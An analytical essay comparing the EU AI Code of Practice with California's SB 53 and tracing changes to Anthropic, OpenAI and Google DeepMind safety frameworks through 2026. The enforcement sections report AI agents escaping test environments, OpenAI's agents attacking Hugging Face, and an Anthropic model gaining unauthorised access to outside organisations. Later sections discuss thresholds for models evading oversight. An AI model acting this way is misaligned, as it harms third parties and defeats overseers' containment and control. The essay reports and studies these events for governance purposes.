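Suppose a company assigns models to risk tiers by the length of the hacking tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a human expert. The first tier starts at two hours, the second at eight and the third at forty. In tests, the company's new model completes 6.5-hour tasks half the time.

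The Code requires a safety margin, partly because testers may not have drawn out everything a model can do. With a margin of 30%, the company would treat the result as 6.5 × 1.3 = 8.45 hours, and the model would need the second tier's safeguards. With a margin of 20%, the result would be 7.8 hours, and the first tier's safeguards would be enough. The Code lists uncertainties that the margin must account for, but it doesn't specify a percentage or where the tiers should begin.

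A company must define measurable tiers based on what models can do. At least one tier must require capabilities that the current model lacks, so the company cannot run out of thresholds as its models improve. Measurable tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks, but for other risks a company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

A signatory must also justify how its tiers ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. SB 53 does not require this justification. If one signatory accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe and another 5%, the AI Office could compare their frameworks and ask the second company why it accepts five times as much risk. But the Code sets no numerical limit for the office to measure them against.

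Frameworks must also be "state of the art", as must methods for evaluating models and for modelling and estimating risks. Samwald and colleagues define this as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. They define "best practice" as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as best at a given time.

Risk tiers, safety margins and safeguards, by contrast, must be "appropriate", which can mean best practice. The wording therefore sets a higher standard for measuring risk than for deciding how much risk to accept. The difference is narrowed by an introductory recital, under which companies will often need at least the state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

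Best practice depends on what the providers themselves accept, so it could deteriorate if they all lowered their standards. The state of the art can improve when one university group publishes a better test, which raises the standard for every signatory without any amendment to the Code. This works like a moving reference with no published edition. The standard can change quickly, but a company cannot look up exactly what it requires on a given day, which is the problem of notice that Chairman Rowland saw in the Senco case. Leading developers should find it easier to keep up than smaller firms because they do much of the research.

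The Code is more specific about security. A company sets its own security goal, but the goal must cover insiders, as well as outside attackers equivalent to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The Code gives no comparable figure for the acceptable chance that a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

A signatory's commitment to protect a model against theft does not apply if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. The exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but it allows a developer outside the Code to end a signatory's commitment by releasing a stronger model for download.

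The code also gives older models some leniency. A company can use a model that was on the market before the chapter came out as a "safe reference model" without having put it through the full procedure. The company must know enough about how the model works and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If a new model is no more capable than the reference model and adds no material risk, the company is exempt from some duties for that model, including giving outside evaluators free access. This resembles OSHA's acceptance of existing limits in 1971, but it has little effect on the most advanced models, which can do much more than those of mid-2025.

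The table compares the Code with SB 53.

| Subject | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | Not clearly required | Required in advance, with a justification |
| Amount of risk allowed | The developer decides | The company decides and must defend its choice |
| Full framework | The developer publishes it, with limited redactions | The AI Office gets it unredacted, and the public gets a summary where necessary |
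| Changes to the framework | Published with reasons within 30 days if material | Sent to the AI Office within five business days, with reasons, and the framework must stay state of the art |
| Reports on a serious cyberattack involving a model | Within 15 days, but only if the attack meets the Act's definition of an incident | Within five days |
| Official approval before release | None | None |

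The Code gives regulators much more information than SB 53 does, but the public may see less. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information.

The AI Office may also get its information late. A company can submit its Model Report on the day it releases the model. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, as long as an interim version explains why the company went ahead with the release. The office may therefore find the explanation unconvincing only after people have started using the model.

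### Who wrote the Code

The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts, working in four groups, to draft the Code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Nine of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the work on the Safety and Security chapter. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they describe themselves as independent AI experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

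About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment during the drafting. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version followed in July 2025.

Model providers had better access to the Code's drafters than most other participants, but their staff did not draft the rules for their own products. Dow's and DuPont's representatives had done so on ACGIH's committee in the 1970s. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that large technology companies had used their access to weaken the Code. They pointed to special workshops in which model providers met the chairs. Most other participants had to rely largely on written comments and large online meetings.

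The Commission had announced the workshops before drafting began, explaining that the Code was addressed mainly to providers. The announcement is a reasonable answer to the charge of secrecy, and the drafters needed to learn how the laboratories tested their models. But it does not show that access was equal, because a company that can explain in a meeting why a measure is unworkable has an advantage over a charity whose written comment is one of hundreds.

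It is harder to show what the companies gained, as the changes to the rules on discrimination illustrate. The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to address. By the third draft, the experts had moved it to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. The final text still leaves it out of the four compulsory risks, but includes non-discrimination among the examples that companies must draw on when they look for other risks.

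The final duty is therefore weaker than the one in the first draft and somewhat stronger than the one in the third. Pressure from companies could explain the initial weakening, and objections from civil society could explain the later strengthening. The drafters might also have decided that capability thresholds suit weapons better than discrimination. The drafts alone do not show which explanation is right.

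The Code's drafts are public, so outsiders can see that the text changed. This is a better record than exists for ACGIH, where correspondence is missing, but it does not show what companies said in the workshops.

Influence over the drafting may also matter less for the Code than it did for the exposure limits. ACGIH's committee chose the numbers, so a company that persuaded the committee changed the limit for everyone. A company that failed to persuade the Code's drafters can still set a high threshold in its own framework, though it then has to convince the AI Office that the threshold is justified.

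### The start of enforcement

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Commission's lack of enforcement powers became a practical problem in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model raised cybersecurity concerns. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported growing frustration with Anthropic in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began. Until then, the Commission depended on Anthropic's cooperation.

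Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, far above SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

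Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls these powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI, and notes that independent evaluations can include access to source code. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation that set out detailed procedures slightly later. The regulation, in force since 10 August, covers how companies must give access to their models, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how it conducts cases that may end in a fine.

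The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. He thinks the requests show that the office now expects providers to have checked whether they are covered, prepared their documents, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

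Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests from the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions to more than 30 companies concerned copyright, and that only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety.

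Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked companies how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. She did not name the companies, but Mondaq (2026) reports that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also reports that the Commission asked what they do when a model breaks out of its test environment.

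### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

That last question concerned real events. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed that the office had sent requests about security and outside evaluation, again without naming the recipients.

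The EU's rules had one clear advantage over SB 53, which California interpreted as not requiring OpenAI to report the attack. The Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act.

It is less certain whether the Commission can penalise what happened. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the tests from which the agents escaped. But Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks that stem from developing a model, a requirement that would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Under the Code, companies should also assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development.

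If the lawyers are right, the Code goes beyond what the Commission can enforce under the Act. A signatory could break its promise to manage risks during testing without breaching a legal duty, so the Commission could not fine it. Excluding research spares ordinary experiments the paperwork, but a test environment connected to the internet can harm people outside the experiment.

On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen, 2026). He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. On 9 October, the Commission's scientific panel on AI held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents. No fine under the new powers was publicly known by early December 2026.

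### How far the AI Office can check

The strictest duties still depend heavily on what companies declare. A company normally reports when its own model crosses the threshold for systemic risk. It then sets the criteria, runs most of the tests and reports the results. Even an honest company may fail to report incidents because it hasn't noticed them.

The AI Office can challenge a declaration more easily than Californian officials can. It can designate a model as posing systemic risk, ask for more samples from a test and carry out its own evaluation. But these checks need skilled staff, and in spring 2026, 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. They have to assess models that change every few months, whereas the few OSHA staff who worked on each standard studied chemicals whose properties stayed the same.

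### Changing the Code

The Code will be reviewed at least every two years, according to the compliance company Dastra, so the first review should come by about summer 2027. Article 56 of the AI Act makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging and facilitating the review and adaptation of codes, particularly as new standards emerge. It sets no fixed date for reviews and gives companies no vote. The Commission and a board of member-state representatives assess whether a code adequately covers the Act's duties.

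In practice the Commission has the most influence, since it appointed the drafters and confirmed the first version. Unlike OSHA under section 6(b), it would not have to prove a significant risk before proposing a stricter measure. But companies can refuse to sign a revised code, which gives them leverage that American employers lack. If several leading developers refused, the AI Office would have to assess each one's alternative methods separately.

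The Commission can also influence how companies apply the existing text. Samwald and colleagues write that companies should interpret the chapter in line with any guidance from the AI Office. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, examines the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It analyses the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist. The Commission added this detail without amending the Code. It could issue guidance on acceptable levels of risk in the same way, although companies might object that this amounted to a new rule.

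Each signatory must review its own framework more often, at least every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. The 1971 exposure limits had no such trigger for review. The review must check both whether the framework is still suitable and whether the company has followed it.

EU lawmakers can also amend the duties themselves. The first major amendment to the AI Act came into force in summer 2026 (Faegre Drinker, *AI Briefing*, 2026), about two years after the Act did.

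Under the Act, providers can rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard replaces it. Standards bodies usually depend on experts whose employers pay for their time, and large companies can afford to send more of them. Industry could therefore have more influence over the standard than it had over the Code, and complying with the standard would give providers a presumption of conformity that complying with the Code does not.

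## How developers have changed their safety frameworks

Anthropic issued five versions of its safety framework between February and July 2026, while OSHA has replaced its exposure limits for only about 18 substances since 1971. An AI developer can rewrite its framework without anyone's approval, although California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish material changes and the reasons for them.

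The table lists the main changes since spring 2025 to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. "Stricter" means that the new text requires more of the company than the old one would have in the same situation, and "looser" means that it requires less. "Unclear" means that the effect depends on something the texts leave open. These labels describe only the wording, since a company can do more or less than its framework requires.

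| Developer and date | Change | Marking | Reason for the marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stops tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk | Looser | The framework covers fewer dangers |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar ones | Looser | Adds a ground for doing less |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from a security standard | Looser | The standard covers fewer potential thieves |
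| Anthropic, February 2026 | Replaces a promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards with plans and recommendations | Looser | Anthropic can proceed in cases where it had promised to stop |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Introduces regular public Risk Reports | Stricter | Anthropic must explain its overall risk every three to six months |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Adds thresholds for "significant" harm below those for "severe" harm | Stricter | Google must assess and reduce some risks earlier |
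| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Recommends stronger security for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Stricter | Adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Adds loss of control and harmful manipulation in a separate legal document | Stricter | OpenAI must manage both, though it has no tiers for manipulation |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Decides that steady progress does not cross its threshold for automated AI research | Unclear | Earlier versions had not settled the question |

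### Anthropic's change from promises to plans

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 ended that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The overall risk depends on what every developer does, so if one company paused while the others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

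The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security that would probably have to reach the fourth level on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. For its own models of this kind, it promises only protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more uses, and policy advice for governments.

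In return, Anthropic took on new duties to publish Risk Reports and maintain a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. If it decides to proceed largely because rivals' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review.

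Researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, gave a mixed assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. They valued the reports and the roadmap but noted that both still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

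The honesty argument has a drawback, because a promise can change a company's behaviour long before anyone tests it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the rewrite by someone who helped METR develop the original idea in 2023, lists this effect as the first goal of such policies. If a company has written that it cannot safely train a certain model without certain safeguards, it has a reason to build them quickly. Anthropic now hopes the roadmap will create the same pressure.

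There is some early evidence that it does. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had been met.

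Anthropic had previously relaxed rules it found hard to follow. In 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). In the next version of the policy, Anthropic itself extended the deadline it had missed to six months. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic said that short deadlines produced rushed, poorer tests, which is plausible.

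### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining the point at which AI speeds up AI research dangerously. On 10 February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said the decision required more subjective judgement than it would like. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later, clarified the new threshold in April and revised it again in July.

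A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research. In its example, normal progress is a ninefold gain, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms. If that takes one year, doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

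The July revision dealt with a less obvious case. Suppose progress would have slowed to a threefold gain per year without AI's help, but AI research tools kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the speed, since two successive threefold gains make a ninefold gain, yet overall progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. It reasoned that if other factors kept slowing research down, progress might continue at the same rate.

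That reasoning concerns how fast models improve, but people also need to understand and check the research that produces them. In the example, AI would already be doing much of that research. A threshold based on overall speed could therefore miss a loss of human oversight if progress did not accelerate.

A critic could suspect Anthropic of changing its early warning threshold as its models approached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR, which had extensive access to private data, thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had revised the threshold's definition only a week before 15 July.

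Anthropic's next actions fit that suspicion less well. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold on its own. The next day it stated in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true. If Anthropic had changed the definition to avoid crossing the threshold, it delayed doing so by only four months.

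Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Anthropic must get an outside review if it removes so much from a Risk Report that readers could not judge the report's conclusions. It also plans to monitor its internal AI development more closely and do more ambitious security research.

### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), dated 15 April, concentrates on three areas of dangerous capability. They no longer include persuasion, which OpenAI tracked under version 1. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them, and argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm.

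Critics were divided on the update as a whole. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a newsletter commentary, rejected the argument about persuasion, noting that version 1 had covered models able to persuade almost anyone to take action. It accepted that society has to respond to many such problems, but did not accept this as an excuse for OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the old, particularly because it addressed misaligned models inside the company, but still inadequate, because the sections on safeguards did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that they worked.

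OpenAI has kept using this framework. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its forthcoming model Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). But in May it had also published a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code.

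The second document covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, which brings back a version of the persuasion risk after about a year. OpenAI sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, which it considers easier to handle by monitoring models after release. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks, so OpenAI appears not to meet this requirement unless the full framework it sends to the AI Office contains them.

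### Google DeepMind's earlier warnings

The clearest move towards stricter wording is in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). Earlier editions attached most safeguards to critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm. Version 3.1 adds tracked levels for dangers that could arise sooner. It was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

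One tracked level covers weapons, and the other covers models whose situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight are strong enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, treated this misalignment risk as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting it. Google must now assess the risk periodically and decide whether it is acceptable.

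A GovAI researcher welcomed these changes in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but found some of them vague. The tracked and critical levels for weapons differ mainly in the words "significant" and "severe", and Google does not explain the difference. It also does not specify which tests would show that a model could undermine human control. A new governance section does not identify who can block a release.

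Google also raised its recommended security level for critical misuse risks from RAND's level 2 to a "level 2+", which adds measures such as background checks and teams dedicated to insider threats. However, Google can accept weaker security if it judges the protection adequate, for example because other companies protect similar models to the same degree.

### Doing less when rivals do less

All three developers can relax their precautions if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI's clause is the most direct, and *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) attributes it to growing competitive pressure. Google DeepMind may consider whether another company's public model is as dangerous as its own and has weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add less risk.

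Under Anthropic's version, competitors' positions can also make the company more cautious. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, it will delay that model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its closest competitors can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it, but might not delay a release to do so.

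The gap between these commitments is large. If Anthropic had three close competitors, two with excellent safeguards and one with almost none, neither commitment to delay would apply, because Anthropic wouldn't be clearly ahead and not all its competitors would be careful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in such cases, but it doesn't promise one.

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for one company but gives poor results when the whole industry follows it. If five companies each had a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and none blocked dangerous requests, a good filter at one company would still leave attackers four other models to use. Each company could then truthfully say that its own model adds little risk, although filters at all five would prevent most of the harm. Google DeepMind accepts this point in its framework, writing that some safeguards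 protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopt them.

A law that binds every developer could solve that problem, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for one. But a law that enforces each company's own framework does not solve it if the framework lets the company weaken its safeguards when a careless rival has done so. OpenAI left its version of this exception out of the document it wrote for SB 53. Google DeepMind appears to have no separate document for the law. If its main framework is also its legal one, it could weaken a safeguard because a rival had done so and still comply.

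### What the new laws added

OpenAI's second document is the best evidence that the laws changed what companies write. The four main risks it covers are the four that the Code makes compulsory. Its description of loss of control closely follows SB 53 in including conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. OpenAI also promises to publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, as SB 53 requires, and to keep the document "state-of-the-art", the Code's term.

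OpenAI wrote in the document that its purpose was to meet "baseline legal requirements". In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise calls its main policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. The main policy has no threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation, two of the risks the Code requires developers to address, so Anthropic would need other documents to cover them.

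This separation may weaken enforcement, because California may be unable to fine a company under SB 53 for breaking the more ambitious promises it makes outside its official framework. The GovAI researcher thought the separation unnecessary and tentatively welcomed Google DeepMind's decision not to copy it. A reasonable argument for the separation is that a company may be more willing to publish ambitious goals if missing one cannot lead to a fine.

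Parts of version 3.1 fit the Code's requirements, though Google DeepMind did not say that it wrote the version to satisfy the Code. The framework includes a formal step for deciding whether risk is acceptable, and Google must review it at least yearly, or sooner if there is reason to doubt its adequacy. Its stronger security against insiders also matches the Code. Anthropic had moved the other way in May 2025, two months before the Code came out, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the security standard for its most dangerous models at the time. It argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risks in question.

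The Future of Life Institute compared the companies' 2025 frameworks with the Code's rules on governance and transparency. Anthropic and OpenAI had named the people or bodies responsible for safety decisions and given their boards a role in oversight. The institute found no oversight body in xAI's framework, and no mention of audits in xAI's or Meta's. It found no public framework from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

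The 2026 texts added some details about oversight and removed others. OpenAI made the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk under EU rules. The institute had taken the names of Google DeepMind's councils for reviewing safety decisions from version 2.0 of the company's framework, but version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function". In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than basic protections. Version 3.4 omits this promise, though Anthropic may still notify officials under other arrangements.

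### Similar thresholds, different words

Companies' frameworks had much in common before these laws took effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published policies and finds shared components, including capability thresholds. Several of these policies predate both SB 53 and the final Code. Resemblance alone is therefore weak evidence of the law's influence, because the law partly copied what companies already did.

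The table compares the thresholds in the latest documents.

| Developer | Help with known weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Could replace all its researchers at up to five times the cost, or doubles the speed of AI progress |
| OpenAI, legal document | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Falls under the tiers for loss of control |
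| Google DeepMind | Gives attackers with low to medium resources help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Could fully automate any of its AI research teams at about the same cost, or substantially speeds up AI progress |

The companies' frameworks cover similar dangers, but a model could cross one company's threshold and not another's. A system that could do all of a developer's AI research at three times the cost of the developer's staff would meet Anthropic's cost test but probably not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI give no number for how much help with a weapon is too much.

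Companies also have commercial reasons to copy each other. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few recruits had done so, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, but it is a plausible explanation of how stricter practices could spread. Looser practices can spread too. GovAI feared this after Anthropic gave up its promise, and OpenAI had adopted its clause about rivals ten months before that.

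### Written safeguards and actual ones

A new commitment sometimes changes what a company evaluates and reports. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses that model against the tracked level for weapons added in the April revision, as well as the critical level. Whether the revision made the model safer depends on the quality of the tests and on what Google did with the results.

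Anthropic's 2025 policy shows how far practice can differ from a strict-looking text. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The gap must have begun by September 2025, when the stricter version 2.2 of the policy was still in force. It may not have broken the policy, which allowed different safeguards for trusted users. But the public learned of it through a Risk Report, a type of document Anthropic introduced in the same revision that loosened its main promise.

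OpenAI wrote in its May 2026 document that it ran models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections by default. Two months later, its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Readers could not have found this weakness by comparing the wording of OpenAI's frameworks.

A company can also be more cautious than its framework requires. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. Anthropic is free to resume releases except in the two cases where version 3.4 of its framework commits it to a delay.
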